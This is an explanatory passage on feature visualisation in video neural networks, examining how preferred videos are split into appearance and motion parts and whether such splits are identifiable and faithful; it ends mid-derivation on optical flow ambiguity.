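# Splitting a neural network's preferred input into assumed parts, such as appearance and motion

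## What does it mean to split a network's preferred input into parts?

Feature visualisation is a method for studying a trained neural network by using a computer to search for an input that makes one element of the network respond strongly. The search produces an image if the network classifies photographs, and a short video if it classifies film clips. The videos are hard to interpret because colour, shape and movement all vary at once. Some researchers therefore rewrite such a video as a combination of simpler parts, for example one still texture and a record of how it moves. Because they choose the kinds of part before they look at the network, the parts may reflect only their assumptions and not the network itself.

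### Units, kernels and video

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input numbers by weights (numbers that training has adjusted), adds up the products and passes the sums on, in most networks after replacing negative sums with zero. A *unit* is one neuron, channel or kernel of the network, and its *activation* is a number that the network computes from the input. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes a neuron, which sits at one position, from a channel, which covers all positions. To get a single number for a channel, the analyst adds up or averages its values over the positions.

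All positions in a channel share a kernel, a small grid of weights. The network lays the kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that falls on it, sums the products, then moves the kernel along and repeats. In a *3D convolution*, the kernel also extends over time, so it covers a small block of pixels and frames. According to *Morph* (2018), a paper on hardware for video networks, a kernel of R × S pixels and T frames, moved over a video of H × W pixels and F frames, produces (H − R + 1) × (W − S + 1) numbers at each of F − T + 1 time steps. When F and T are both 1, this is ordinary image convolution.

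A kernel that spans several frames can respond to change. For example, a kernel with weights of −1, 0 and +1 on the same pixel in three consecutive frames outputs the pixel's brightness in the third frame minus its brightness in the first, which is zero for anything that stands still. A kernel that covers only one frame cannot compute this. *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (2017) describes the frame-by-frame alternative, which runs the same 2D filters over every frame and merges the frames only at the top of the network.

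*Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) compared kernels of different depths on a set of human action videos. Kernels one frame deep did clearly worse than kernels three, five or seven frames deep, and three frames worked best. The final network, C3D, uses 3 × 3 × 3 kernels throughout and takes in 16 frames at a time. In its first layer, a kernel for colour video has 81 weights (three frames of nine pixels, with three colour values each), so each unit computes one weighted sum of 81 values from three successive frames. A unit in the second layer depends on five frames. These sums are not divided into one part for appearance and another for motion.

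### Searching for a preferred input

*Activation maximisation* turns training around: the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the goal as x\* = argmax f(x), where f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for the input x. The search usually starts from random noise and repeats one step many times (1,000 times in their experiments):

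x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

The gradient ∂f/∂x gives, for each pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value increased slightly, and η sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient ascent, and an input it produces is called a *preferred input* of the unit, meaning only that the unit responds strongly to it.

There are usually many preferred inputs, because the function f has many separate peaks and the search climbs one of them, depending on where it began. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, measured how much the images that strongly excite a real neuron can differ. They trained a network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to pictures. For each neuron, they then searched for 20 images that were as different from one another as possible but all kept at least 85% of the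 highest predicted response. When they showed these images to the mice, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to the single best image. The 20 images were nearly identical for some neurons and very different for others.

Plain gradient ascent has a more immediate problem, which is that its results mostly look like static. Networks respond strongly to fine, high-frequency patterns that hardly occur in real pictures, and the gradient leads straight to them. So analysts add a *regulariser*, a term that favours some solutions over others. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the general form as

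x\* = argmax [ L(x) − λR(x) ]

where L is the response to maximise, R is large for implausible images and λ sets how much implausibility counts. A common choice for R, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that smooth images win. Other methods pursue the same end without a formula for R. Some shift or rotate the image slightly before every step, which removes patterns that work only in one exact position. Others restrict the search to images that a separately trained image generator can produce. Generators give the most lifelike pictures and, for this purpose, the least informative ones: Olah and colleagues warned that it may be unclear which features come from the network and which from the generator, and Fel and colleagues call the two contributions impossible to disentangle.

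A regulariser is one piece of the *prior*, which here means everything the analyst assumes before looking at the network, including the choice of parts. (In statistics, the word usually means a probability distribution.) The prior can determine what a unit seems to respond to. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, studied a network with separate inputs for colour images and motion. With a penalty on rapid change over time, one unit's preferred input showed coloured blobs and round shapes moving in straight lines, so the unit looked like a billiards detector. Without the penalty, the unit's preferred motion input became an accelerating explosion in several directions. The colour image also changed, although its own regulariser had stayed the same. Feichtenhofer and colleagues conclude that the unit tolerates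 a range of speeds, which is plausible because both motions excite it. But anyone who had seen only the slow version would have thought that the unit specifically prefers steady motion, when the steadiness came from the penalty.

Even if the prior had no influence on a preferred input, that input would not show what the unit does in practice. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues searched standard image networks for channels that don't respond to any picture in the ImageNet training set. They found 156 in ResNet-50, a widely used network, or 0.69% of its channels. The preferred inputs of these silent channels look no different from those of working ones. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, no one can use a unit's preferred input to predict how it will respond to other inputs.

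### Splits in use

A *split* describes an input as a combination of parts whose kinds the analyst has chosen in advance. It also needs a rule for recombining the parts. *Feature Visualization in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Li, 2025) splits a kernel's preferred video into a still texture and a field of movements, an idea related to optical flow (the estimation of how each point in a video moves from frame to frame). It does this after the search for that video has finished, while some other methods build the split into the search.

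Fel and colleagues split an image into Fourier amplitude and phase. Any image is a sum of regular ripples that differ in fineness and direction. A ripple's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is the position of its crests. Fel and colleagues set all the amplitudes to their average over natural photographs and let gradient ascent change only the phases, reasoning that people recognise objects mainly by phase. This halves the number of values to find and keeps out the high-frequency static. It also makes the amplitudes the same for every unit of every network, so half of the description carries no information about the unit.

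Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, borrowed the division between centre and surround from the physiology of vision. A stimulus in the centre excites a neuron, while one in the surround mainly modifies the response. To find the border in an artificial unit, they presented striped discs of growing diameter and took the size at which the response reached 95% of its peak. They then optimised the image inside the border, held it fixed, and searched for the surround that most weakened or most strengthened the response. On average, the surround that weakened it most looked like the centre. This finding is informative, and an untrained network did not show it, but the border is less well founded. Pan and colleagues point out that such units have no clear separation between centre and surround, and some of the units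 responded to the surround alone. The border also depends on the chosen threshold, since 90% would presumably have given a smaller centre.

Ding and colleagues divided the visual field by comparing the 20 exciting images they had for each neuron. Many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one region but responded to almost any crop from a particular texture in the other. Here the variation among the images gave some evidence for where to put the boundary, which a single preferred input could not have given.

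In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) search in two stages for videos that a model predicts will excite a given region of the human brain. They first test 400 still images, then test 200 ways of setting the best one in motion. They justify this split by saying that content and movement can be optimised largely independently. For a region that responds to faces, the two-stage search beat a direct search over whole videos by 0.13 ± 0.04 in the model's arbitrary units. For MT, a region that responds to motion, the difference was 0.09 ± 0.14, which is compatible with no advantage.

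### Is the split unique?

Suppose someone multiplies two whole numbers greater than one and reports only the product, 12. The numbers could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, and the product alone is not enough to determine which. A rule such as "choose the closest pair" gives 3 and 4. The rule always gives an answer, but the answer is correct only if the person picked numbers close together. The answer also depends on which numbers are allowed as factors. If decimals are allowed, there are infinitely many pairs, and the same rule gives the square root of 12, about 3.46, for both numbers.

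A split is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, apart from harmless relabelling such as writing 4 × 3 for 3 × 4. Different splits that reproduce the same input equally well are *equivalent splits*. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to explanations of language models, grouping hypotheses that cannot be told apart using the available interactions. It gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

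One can resolve an ambiguity by adding an assumption, like the closest-pair rule, or, much better, by adding data. If the person also reports that the first number times 5 makes 15, then the numbers were 3 and 4, and no rule is needed. When a preferred input is split into parts, a smoothness penalty on the parts often picks one split, as the closest-pair rule picks one pair. The penalty may well be sensible, but the split is then unique because of an assumption the analyst added.

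### Does the network use the parts?

A description is *faithful* if it matches what the network computes, as shown by how the network responds to new inputs or to interventions (deliberate changes to its internal values). Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the description and the network to produce the same outputs, from the stronger explanatory faithfulness, which also requires their intermediate steps to match. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) keeps this distinction and adds that faithfulness can be approximate and holds relative to a particular range of inputs.

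Splitting a preferred video into parts that rebuild it perfectly is not enough to meet either standard. It shows that the parts describe the video, but if the analyst fitted them after the search was over, the network had no role in the fit. A comparison by Tang and colleagues comes closer to a test. When they froze each optimised video at its first frame, the predicted response fell by 0.61 in MT and by 0.14 in the face region. Movement evidently affects the prediction, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model handles movement separately from content, because a unit that mixed the two inseparably would also respond less to a frozen frame.

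Even when a preferred input splits into parts in only one way, the parts may not explain how the unit responds. Suppose a unit takes in a whole number n and has the activation 12 − |n − 12|. Its preferred input is 12, which has a unique prime factorization, 2 × 2 × 3, so no closest-pair rule is needed to choose the split. But the activation depends only on the distance from 12. It is 11 for both 11 and 13, which share no prime factors with 12, and 0 for 24, which has all of 12's prime factors. The factors correctly describe the preferred input but do not help predict the unit's response to other inputs.

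A faithful interpretation of a network need not be unique either. The logical function XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It can be computed as "at least one, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR without error and tested two candidate recipes on it, including by intervening on its internal values. Both got perfect scores. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly concludes from definitions that changing the level of abstraction yields several faithful interpretations, if an interpretation counts as faithful whenever its outputs stay within a set error of the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that the ideal explanation of a network, in terms of its own learned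 structure, is unique. Even if they are right, the usual tests did not single out that explanation in the XOR network.

Suppose an analyst has a clip that strongly excites a unit in a video network and has rewritten it as a texture and a set of movements. Could a different texture with different movements have produced the same clip? If so, was the published pair selected because of something about the unit, or because of a smoothness penalty? And does changing the texture or the movements, while holding the other fixed, affect the unit's activation in the way the split suggests? The answers determine whether the split gives us information about the network or only restates the analyst's assumptions.

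## How are preferred videos split into appearance and motion, and what does each method assume?

Li and Li extract two parts, which in this example are the texture and the movements. Their method first searches for the preferred video in the ordinary way, then fits the two parts to that video.

### From noise to a texture and its movements

The search starts from 16 frames of random noise, each with 128 × 128 pixels and three colour values per pixel. In their main experiments, Li and Li use I3D, a 3D convolutional network trained on clips of human actions, and take 1,500 steps to raise the chosen kernel's output, summed over the whole clip. They randomly shift and rescale the clip slightly in time and space. No term penalises change from one frame to the next, so any patch of the clip can flicker.

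Researchers looking for preferred images often adjust an image's Fourier components (the waves that add up to the image) instead of its pixels. Li and Li tried this for video and got visual artefacts. The strengths of these components span a much wider range in video than in still images, and a fixed scale that suits one kernel may not suit another. Li and Li therefore optimise the pixels directly.

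The second stage relies on the *warp model*, the assumption that every frame is a resampled copy of a single still image, the *template*. For frame t, a *displacement field* D_t gives each pixel p an offset, and the pixel takes its colour from the template I at the offset position:

V_t(p) = I(p + D_t(p))

Suppose one row of the template has brightness values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. An offset of +1 at every pixel gives a frame that begins 2, 3, 4, 5, so the pattern has moved one place to the left. The pattern moves in the opposite direction to the offset because each pixel takes its value from the position the offset points to. If an offset is not a whole number, the software blends neighbouring pixels. All the colours in a frame come from the template, so an object that appears halfway through the clip must already be somewhere in the template.

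The template and the 16 displacement fields start as random numbers. Over 2,000 steps, the fit adjusts them to reduce the sum of four terms:

- the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between each frame and its rebuilt version, averaged over the frames
- the total variation of the displacement fields, also averaged over the frames, which is large if neighbouring pixels have very different offsets
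- the total variation of the template
- the squared difference between the template and the first frame of the video

Li and Li add these terms without weights, so the balance between them depends on the units. The reconstruction error is an average over 16 frames, while the similarity term concerns one image. A given difference between the template and the first frame therefore adds 16 times as much to the sum as the same error in one rebuilt frame. Li and Li don't say whether they measure offsets in pixels or on the scale of their sampling software, which runs from −1 to 1 across the frame. On a frame 128 pixels wide, switching from that scale to pixels would multiply a penalty proportional to the offsets by 64 for the same movements.

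The template has 49,152 adjustable values and the displacement fields have 524,288, which together is nearly three quarters of the 786,432 values in the video itself. With so many adjustable values, a close reconstruction would be weak evidence that the video really consists of one moving texture.

Because of the similarity term, the template should end up close to a smoothed first frame. Li and Li interpret it as the kernel's texture preference, but the first frame is an odd choice for showing that preference. As a kernel three frames deep slides through a clip, it covers a middle frame at three successive positions and the first frame at only one (or two, if the network pads the clip with blank frames). The first frame therefore affects the summed output less than a middle frame does, and the search has shaped it less. It would be at least as reasonable to interpret a template close to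 the eighth frame as the preferred texture, and that template might look different.

### What Li and Li's comparisons establish

Li and Li reject the usual optical flow methods because these assume that neighbouring points move in similar ways, which fails for random or incoherent motion. Yet their own fit penalises differences between neighbouring offsets. It can still produce incoherent motion where the video clearly shows it, because the reconstruction error can outweigh the penalty. But where several offsets would give the same colour, as in uniform or repetitive areas of the template, the penalty favours the offset closest to its neighbours.

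An experiment by Li and Li shows how much the parts depend on the terms used to fit them. They kept the preferred video of one kernel from the fourth stage of I3D fixed and fitted the parts four times, first with the reconstruction error alone, then adding in turn smoothness of the displacement fields, smoothness of the template, and similarity to the first frame. The smoothness terms removed much of the noise, and the similarity term made the template more coherent. Without a coherent template, Li and Li found the displacement fields difficult to interpret. They conclude that all four terms are necessary for "accurate and interpretable visualizations".

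The experiment is much better evidence that the split is "interpretable" than that it is "accurate". The video was the same each time and the network played no role, so the differences between the four results come from the added terms and perhaps from the random starting values. If all four results rebuild the video equally well, they are equivalent splits, and Li and Li chose the one that was easiest to read. The paper shows the rebuilt video only for the full set of terms, so readers can't tell whether the other three match it.

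They also tried a single-stage version, which optimised the template and the displacement fields together using the network's response. This often failed to reach a meaningful result, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation. That may be right, because appearance and motion depend on each other and a bad start in one can spoil the other. But the kernel has some influence over the parts in this version, so the failure could also mean that warped copies of one template don't excite these kernels very much. Comparing the activations that the two versions reach would be a first step towards finding out which explanation is right.

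Li and Li judge all of this by eye. They point out that no one knows the correct template or displacement fields, so the standard measures of image quality, which compare a result with a reference, do not apply. This is true of the parts, but the rebuilt video can be compared with the video from the first stage. The fit computes the difference between them at every step, but the paper does not report it. It also omits the kernel's activation for the rebuilt video, which would take one pass through the network to compute. The activation matters because networks respond strongly to fine patterns and smoothing the template removes them, so a rebuilt video could look almost identical to the original and excite the kernel far less.

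### Does jitter mean movement?

Li and Li applied their method to kernels in I3D, in C3D and in a 3D VQ-VAE, a network that compresses videos into a code and then rebuilds them. They report that many kernels prefer patches of texture that jitter in place, with interleaved patches moving in different directions. In deeper layers the motion is more complex and varies more from frame to frame. They compare this to the variety of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. They illustrate the finding with four kernels and do not report how many others show it.

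The split doesn't cause all of the jitter, since Li and Li also describe the optimised videos themselves as repetitive and jittery. But the warp model can represent change only as displacement, so it turns flicker into movement. For example, if a row of pixels has the brightness values 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 and its contrast halves, the row becomes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. Nothing has moved, but the warp model reproduces the new row exactly, with offsets of +½, 0, +½, 0 and −½. The leftmost pixel now takes its value from halfway between 0 and 2. If the contrast rises and falls repeatedly, the offsets shrink and grow with it, and the displacement fields show neighbouring spots moving back and forth in different directions. This looks much like the reported finding, so the displacement fields alone can't rule out that the kernels respond to flicker, though the resemblance doesn't prove that they do.

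The smoothness penalty may contribute to the patches. Total variation usually sums the absolute differences between neighbours, so an abrupt border adds no more to the penalty than a gradual change of the same size. Every small irregularity within a region increases the penalty, so minimising it favours fields made of uniform patches. Some versions square the differences, which favours gradual change instead. Li and Li don't specify which version they use.

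The search could also reward repeated change, as Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024) found in a model of the mouse retina in *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*. They trained a network to predict the responses of retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain, and searched for videos that would maximise a cell's average predicted response over 0.66 seconds. Some of these videos oscillated rapidly because some cells respond only briefly to any change, so a video has to stimulate them repeatedly to keep the average high. When Höfling and colleagues maximised the response over a shorter period, the oscillations disappeared. Li and Li sum the kernel's output over the whole clip, which could have the same effect. Maximising the output at a single time step would show whether the jitter remains.

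### Treating all change as a change in brightness

Höfling and colleagues also split their preferred videos, but with a *separable model*, which describes a video as a sum of still patterns, each multiplied by its own time course. They kept only one pattern for each of the two colour channels, green and ultraviolet:

V_t(p) ≈ s · u(t) · v(p)

Here v is the pattern, u is its time course and s is the overall strength. To find them, Höfling and colleagues wrote each channel as a table with 50 rows, one per frame, and 288 columns, one per pixel. They then used singular value decomposition to find the product of one column and one row that comes closest to the table. They acknowledge that this removes any dependence between space and time. As a result, the pattern can grow stronger, fade or reverse its contrast, but it can't move across the frame.

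The warp model and this version of the separable model therefore give simple descriptions of different videos. The warp model can describe a bright dot moving one pixel to the right with a uniform offset, but a single separable pattern can't describe it, because the pattern can't be bright first in one place and then in another. The row with fading contrast needs only one separable pattern, but the warp model needs different offsets at different pixels to describe it. An analyst who fits only the warp model to a preferred video will always find movement, and one who fits only a single separable pattern will always find flicker. Fitting both and comparing their errors would at least show which describes the video better, if they have similar numbers of adjustable values.

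Unlike Li and Li, Höfling and colleagues tested the simplified videos. They rebuilt 11 preferred videos from their patterns and time courses and showed these to isolated mouse retinas. The model had predicted that one type of cell would respond very selectively when green light decreases and ultraviolet light increases, as may happen when the animal's gaze moves from the ground to the sky, and the experiment confirmed this. Since the cells were shown the rebuilt videos rather than the originals, this selectivity does not depend on anything the split removed.

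### Separate inputs for images and motion

The earlier work by Feichtenhofer and colleagues studied *two-stream networks*, which have one set of layers for a colour image and another for optical flow, so it did not need to split a video. A separate program computes the flow from the video beforehand. In the main example, the two streams meet at a fusion layer, the network's last convolutional layer. Feichtenhofer and colleagues chose a unit in this layer and searched for its preferred colour image and sequence of flow fields at the same time. The search does not require the image and flow to match, so there may be no video that contains the optimised image and also produces the optimised flow.

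For each channel c, they maximise

a_c(x) / (ρ² · â_c) − λR(x)

where a_c(x) is the channel's activation summed over all positions, ρ is the width of the input area that can affect one unit, and â_c is the highest activation that the channel reached on a set of real videos. The regulariser R has two parts. One penalises extreme values, and the other is

Σ [ κ(x_h² + x_v²) + χx_t² ]

where x_h, x_v and x_t are the differences between neighbouring values horizontally, vertically and over time. A high κ suppresses fine spatial detail, and a high χ suppresses rapid change. Feichtenhofer and colleagues apply this penalty ten times more strongly to the flow than to the colour image, on the assumption that flow is generally smoother. To study speed, they fix κ at 1 and vary χ between 0 and 10.

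The billiards unit's preferred video showed the straight-line motion when χ was above zero and the explosive burst when χ was zero. Two years later, *Deep insights into convolutional networks for video recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues, 2020) added the unit's responses to real test videos. The unit responds more strongly to billiards than any other unit in its layer does. The ten categories it responds to most strongly also include table tennis and football juggling, which fit the idea of moving balls, and fencing and lunges, which don't.

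With strong smoothing in both space and time, another unit's preferred inputs were a skin-coloured blob and a horizontal movement in the same place. Feichtenhofer and colleagues suggest that this might represent the head of someone playing the tabla, a pair of hand drums. Without a penalty on change over time, the image showed a drum with shapes like hands and arms near it, and the flow oscillated rapidly where the hands would strike. The unit is probably related to tabla playing in either case, but the analyst's choice of penalty seems to determine whether it looks like a head detector or a hand detector.

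The conclusion that units tolerate a range of speeds is fairly convincing in lower layers. A unit whose preferred flow consists of blobs moving upwards keeps that direction at every setting of χ, while the speed changes with the prior, so direction is more likely than speed to be something the unit itself selects. For the billiards unit, the kind of motion also changes, between a burst and straight lines. Comparing the unit's activations at the different settings would help explain this. If the burst excites the unit much more, the straight lines are mainly a compromise with the penalty. If both excite it about equally, the unit is tolerant and χ determines which of several suitable motions appears.

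Feichtenhofer and colleagues also conclude that the fusion units truly link appearance and motion, because the billiards unit's colour image changed along with χ, which directly affects only the flow. This evidence is weaker than it seems. The two streams first meet at the fusion layer, which is a convolution, so before negative values are set to zero, the unit's value at each position is the sum of one term from the image and one from the flow. The flow has no effect on which image maximizes this sum. It can matter only by pushing the total above or below zero, which determines the positions where changes to the image make a difference. The colour image may have changed for this reason, or because each search starts from random noise and shifts the input randomly at every step.

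Repeating the search from many starting points at each value of χ would show whether the colour image varies more between values than within one. Another test would pair each colour image with each flow and measure all four activations. If the unit adds the two streams, replacing the slow flow with the fast one changes the activation by the same amount with either image. If the amount differs between the images, the unit's response to one stream depends on the other.

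Similarity between the appearance and motion inputs is not good evidence that they are linked. The journal version warns that, below the fusion layer, the image and the flow shown side by side come from different units in different streams. Feichtenhofer and colleagues also found similar spatial patterns in both streams of another network, even though those streams had no connection during training. They attribute the similarity to the starting weights, since both streams began from a network trained on photographs.

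Separate inputs have the practical advantage of suggesting hypotheses about motion alone. The network distinguished clips of people applying lipstick from clips of people applying eye make-up more reliably than one would expect from such similar scenes. The preferred flow of the lipstick unit contained moving eyes. Feichtenhofer and colleagues suspect that the network uses an incidental pattern in the data, which is that people hold their eyes still while eye make-up is applied. One could check this by showing the network lipstick clips in which the eyes don't move.

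### Building the movement into the kernel

In *Explainable 3D Convolutional Neural Networks by Learning Temporal Transformations* (2020), Ras, Ambrogioni and colleagues build the split into the network. An ordinary 3D kernel has independent weights for each of its frames. In their version, training sets the weights for the first frame, and each later frame is a shifted, rotated or rescaled copy of the one before. Four numbers describe each step: two for the shift, one for the angle and one for the scale. A 3 × 3 × 3 kernel then has 17 adjustable numbers instead of 27.

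The movements are easy to read from the trained weights. In one layer, for example, the transformation for channel 141 combines zooming out, moving up and to the left, and rotating anticlockwise. Preferred inputs did not help with interpretation. For an ordinary 3D network, activation maximisation produced patterns with no visible continuity between frames. For the new network, Ras and colleagues optimised a single image and repeated it as a video. The result was more structured but still uninterpretable.

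The network computes with these parts, so they are present in it, but they describe the kernel and not necessarily the videos that excite it. Above the first layer, a kernel operates on the outputs of earlier layers, so a kernel that zooms out need not respond best to a video that zooms out. The method also works only for networks built this way, which behave differently from ordinary ones. On a set of everyday and sports actions, the new kernels raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in both designs that Ras and colleagues tested. On a set of hand gestures, they lowered it from 89.9% to 84.9% in one design and from 81.6% to 74.5% in the other. One plausible explanation is that recognising gestures depends on changes over time that a single pattern, moving as a whole, can't capture. If so, a split that imposes this form on an ordinary network's kernels would miss the same changes.

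### Different starts, different preferred inputs

Li and Li show one preferred video per kernel, while Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran every search five times. They used TRIBE v2, which predicts activity across the human cortex from the internal activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. For each of seven brain regions, they searched for pictures that would excite that region more than the rest of the cortex. To save computation, they optimised a single still picture and repeated it for all 64 frames, so nothing in their videos moves.

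For a region that responds to faces, all five pictures contained facial features such as eyes, noses or jaws, but in different arrangements. The picture with the strongest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend looking at several results and choosing a representative one by eye. In their own overview, they replaced one of the five with the clearest face that their method had ever produced. This is reasonable for an illustration, and they disclose it, but selecting recognisable results is another prior. Someone who saw only the clearest face would overestimate how closely the model's preference resembles a face. The best optimised picture raised the predicted response to 0.34, while a photograph of a real face reached only 0.08, so most of what excites the model is something that an ordinary portrait doesn't contain. (They tried only one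 photograph.)

The results for MT, the region that responds to motion, pose a problem for any split into appearance and motion. All five searches produced motionless videos with sharp streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, yet the predicted response was the highest of the seven regions. Bladon and Bent suggest that V-JEPA 2 has learned to respond to visual signs of motion that also occur in still images. They add that they can't tell this apart from a response to real motion unless they also optimise change over time. Li and Li's method would include such streaks in the template and count them as texture. A template can therefore show what a unit detects about motion, which an analyst will miss by looking for motion only in the displacement fields.

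Repeated searches help separate stable features from accidental ones, though they don't solve this problem. The streaks appeared every time, while the arrangement of the faces varied. One could test a split the same way, by repeating both the search and the fit from different starting points and trusting only the properties of the texture and movements that recur. Recurrence is necessary but not sufficient, because a strong prior also produces the same feature every time.

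### Steering the search instead of splitting the result

An analyst can also impose assumptions about appearance and motion during the search. Tang and colleagues first choose the best still image, then look for ways to animate it. Animation raised the predicted response by a further 0.27 on average, but this method is unlikely to find a video whose frames are all unremarkable as stills.

*Leaping Into Memories* (Stergiou and Deligiannis, 2023) does not split videos into appearance and motion, but uses other assumptions to get recognisable videos of whole action categories. The search starts from noise and changes it to bring the network's average activations closer to those for a real clip of the action. A second term uses another network, the verifier, to favour activations typical of real videos. A third term, temporal coherence, favours similar activations for consecutive frames and different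 ones for frames further apart.

The results are far more recognisable than those of plain activation maximisation. For one 3D network, the proportion of synthesised videos that the network assigned to the intended category rose from 41.4% to 86.7%, and the proportion that the verifier assigned to it rose from 5.8% to 68.5%. The verifier is not an independent test, since it helped to shape the videos, but the real clip alone had already raised its rate to 53.1%. However, the clip and the verifier can make the videos recognisable, as can the network under study.

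The temporal coherence term had an especially large effect. The videos hardly moved when Stergiou and Deligiannis applied it to every layer, but moved continuously when they applied it only to the last layer. They reasonably chose the version with movement, because a nearly static video shows little about an action such as dancing. But both results came from the same network and the same action, so the amount of movement in such a video can't by itself show how much the network relies on motion.

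### The assumptions compared

The methods differ in what they divide and what they count as motion. The table lists the assumptions that most affect how to interpret the parts.

| Method | Parts | How the parts combine | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | One template and a displacement field for each frame | Each frame resamples the template | All change is displacement; neighbouring offsets are similar; the template is smooth and resembles the first frame |
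| Höfling and colleagues | One still pattern and one time course per colour channel | Multiplication | All change is a change in the strength or sign of a fixed pattern |
| Feichtenhofer and colleagues | A colour image and a sequence of flow fields | Only inside the network | Flow is smoother than images; χ limits how fast it changes; image and flow need not belong to one possible video |
| Ras and colleagues | The first frame of a kernel and the steps that follow | Each frame of the kernel transforms the one before | The whole pattern shifts, rotates or changes size together |
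| Tang and colleagues | A still image and a way of animating it | Animation of the chosen image | The best starting image is one that already works well as a still |
| Bladon and Bent | A still image only | Repetition for 64 frames | A motionless video can reveal what a region responds to |
| Stergiou and Deligiannis | None; the search produces a whole video | Not applicable | A real clip and a second network show what the video should contain; the last layer's activations change gradually |

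## Why can the same video be split in many ways?

*Optical flow* is the apparent velocity of the brightness pattern at each point of a video. Horn and Schunck (1981), in *Determining Optical Flow*, showed that the brightness changes at a single point are not enough to compute it without an extra assumption. The warp model has the same problem and others, because the analyst must find the template as well as the movements.

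### One equation, two unknowns

Let E(x, y, t) be the brightness at position (x, y) and time t. Suppose that the piece of the pattern at this position moves with horizontal velocity u and vertical velocity v, and that its brightness stays constant. After a short time dt, it has the same brightness at a new position:

E(x + u dt, y + v dt, t + dt) = E(x, y, t)

For small dt, the left-hand side is approximately E + E_x u dt + E_y v dt + E_t dt. Here E_x and E_y are the rates at which brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom, and E_t is the rate at which it changes over time at a fixed pixel. Subtracting E from both sides and dividing by dt gives the brightness constraint:

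E_x u + E_y v + E_t = 0

The video gives E_x, E_y and E_t, which leaves one equation for the two unknowns u and v. For example, suppose brightness rises by 3 per pixel to the right and by 4 per pixel downwards, and the pixel darkens by 10 per frame. Then 3u + 4v = 10. The pattern could be moving 2 pixels right and 1 down per frame, or 2 left and 4 down, or at any other velocity that satisfies this equation. All these velocities have the same component in the direction in which brightness rises fastest, 10/5 = 2 pixels per frame. The component at right angles to that direction can have any value.

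Someone who watches a long straight edge through a small hole can see how fast it moves at right angles to its length, but not whether it also slides along its length. This is the *aperture problem*. Colour sometimes helps, because each of the three colour channels gives its own equation for the motion. But at a border between two plain colours, all three channels change in the same direction, so the three equations describe the same line of possible motions.

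Horn and Schunck resolved the ambiguity by assuming that neighbouring points have similar velocities. Their method looks for the velocities that minimise the following quantity, summed over the image:

(E_x u + E_y v + E_t)² + α² (u_x² + u_y² + v_x² + v_y²)

The first bracket measures how badly the velocities violate the brightness constraint. The second measures how much they differ from place to place, and α sets how much such differences count. The computer improves its estimates in repeated steps. At each pixel it takes the average velocity of the neighbours, (ū, v̄), and moves it towards the line of permitted velocities:

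u = ū − E_x r / (α² + E_x² + E_y²)

v = v̄ − E_y r / (α² + E_x² + E_y²)

where r = E_x ū + E_y v̄ + E_t. If α is very small, the result is the point on the line closest to the neighbours' average. In the example, an average of (5, 5) leads to the velocity (2, 1), while an average of (1, 8) leads to (−2, 4). The brightness values at the pixel are identical in both cases, so the neighbours alone account for the difference.

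Where brightness is uniform, E_x and E_y are zero and each pixel takes the average velocity of its neighbours. Velocities then spread inwards from the region's border, as heat spreads through a metal plate. The method fills the region with plausible velocities even though the video contains no evidence about movement there.

The assumption works well if it is true. Horn and Schunck tested their method on artificial videos of 32 × 32 pixels, whose exact velocities they could calculate. When the whole pattern moved together, the estimates from two frames came within about 10% of the correct values, with the worst errors where brightness varied little. For a rotating ball and a rotating cylinder, the worst errors were at the outlines, where the velocity changes abruptly and the assumption fails.

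*A Database and Evaluation Methodology for Optical Flow*, a survey by Baker, Scharstein and colleagues (2010), reports that most later methods also combine terms for the fit to the video and for the prior. Activation maximisation with a regulariser has the same form. In both cases the prior has the most influence where the data are weakest.

### Changing the template

In Horn and Schunck's problem, both frames are given and only the movement is unknown. In the warp model, the template is unknown too. Let ψ_t(p) = p + D_t(p) be the place in the template from which pixel p of frame t takes its colour. The warp model then becomes V_t = I ∘ ψ_t, which means "apply ψ_t, then look up the colour in I". For any invertible map φ of the template's positions,

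I ∘ ψ_t = (I ∘ φ⁻¹) ∘ (φ ∘ ψ_t)

because φ⁻¹ undoes φ. The right-hand side is a different split of the same video. Its template is a rearranged copy of I, and its displacement fields compensate for the rearrangement.

Consider again the template row with brightness values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Let the first frame use an offset of 0 everywhere and the second an offset of +1, so that their first four pixels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 2, 3, 4, 5. If φ turns the template round, the following two splits are equivalent:

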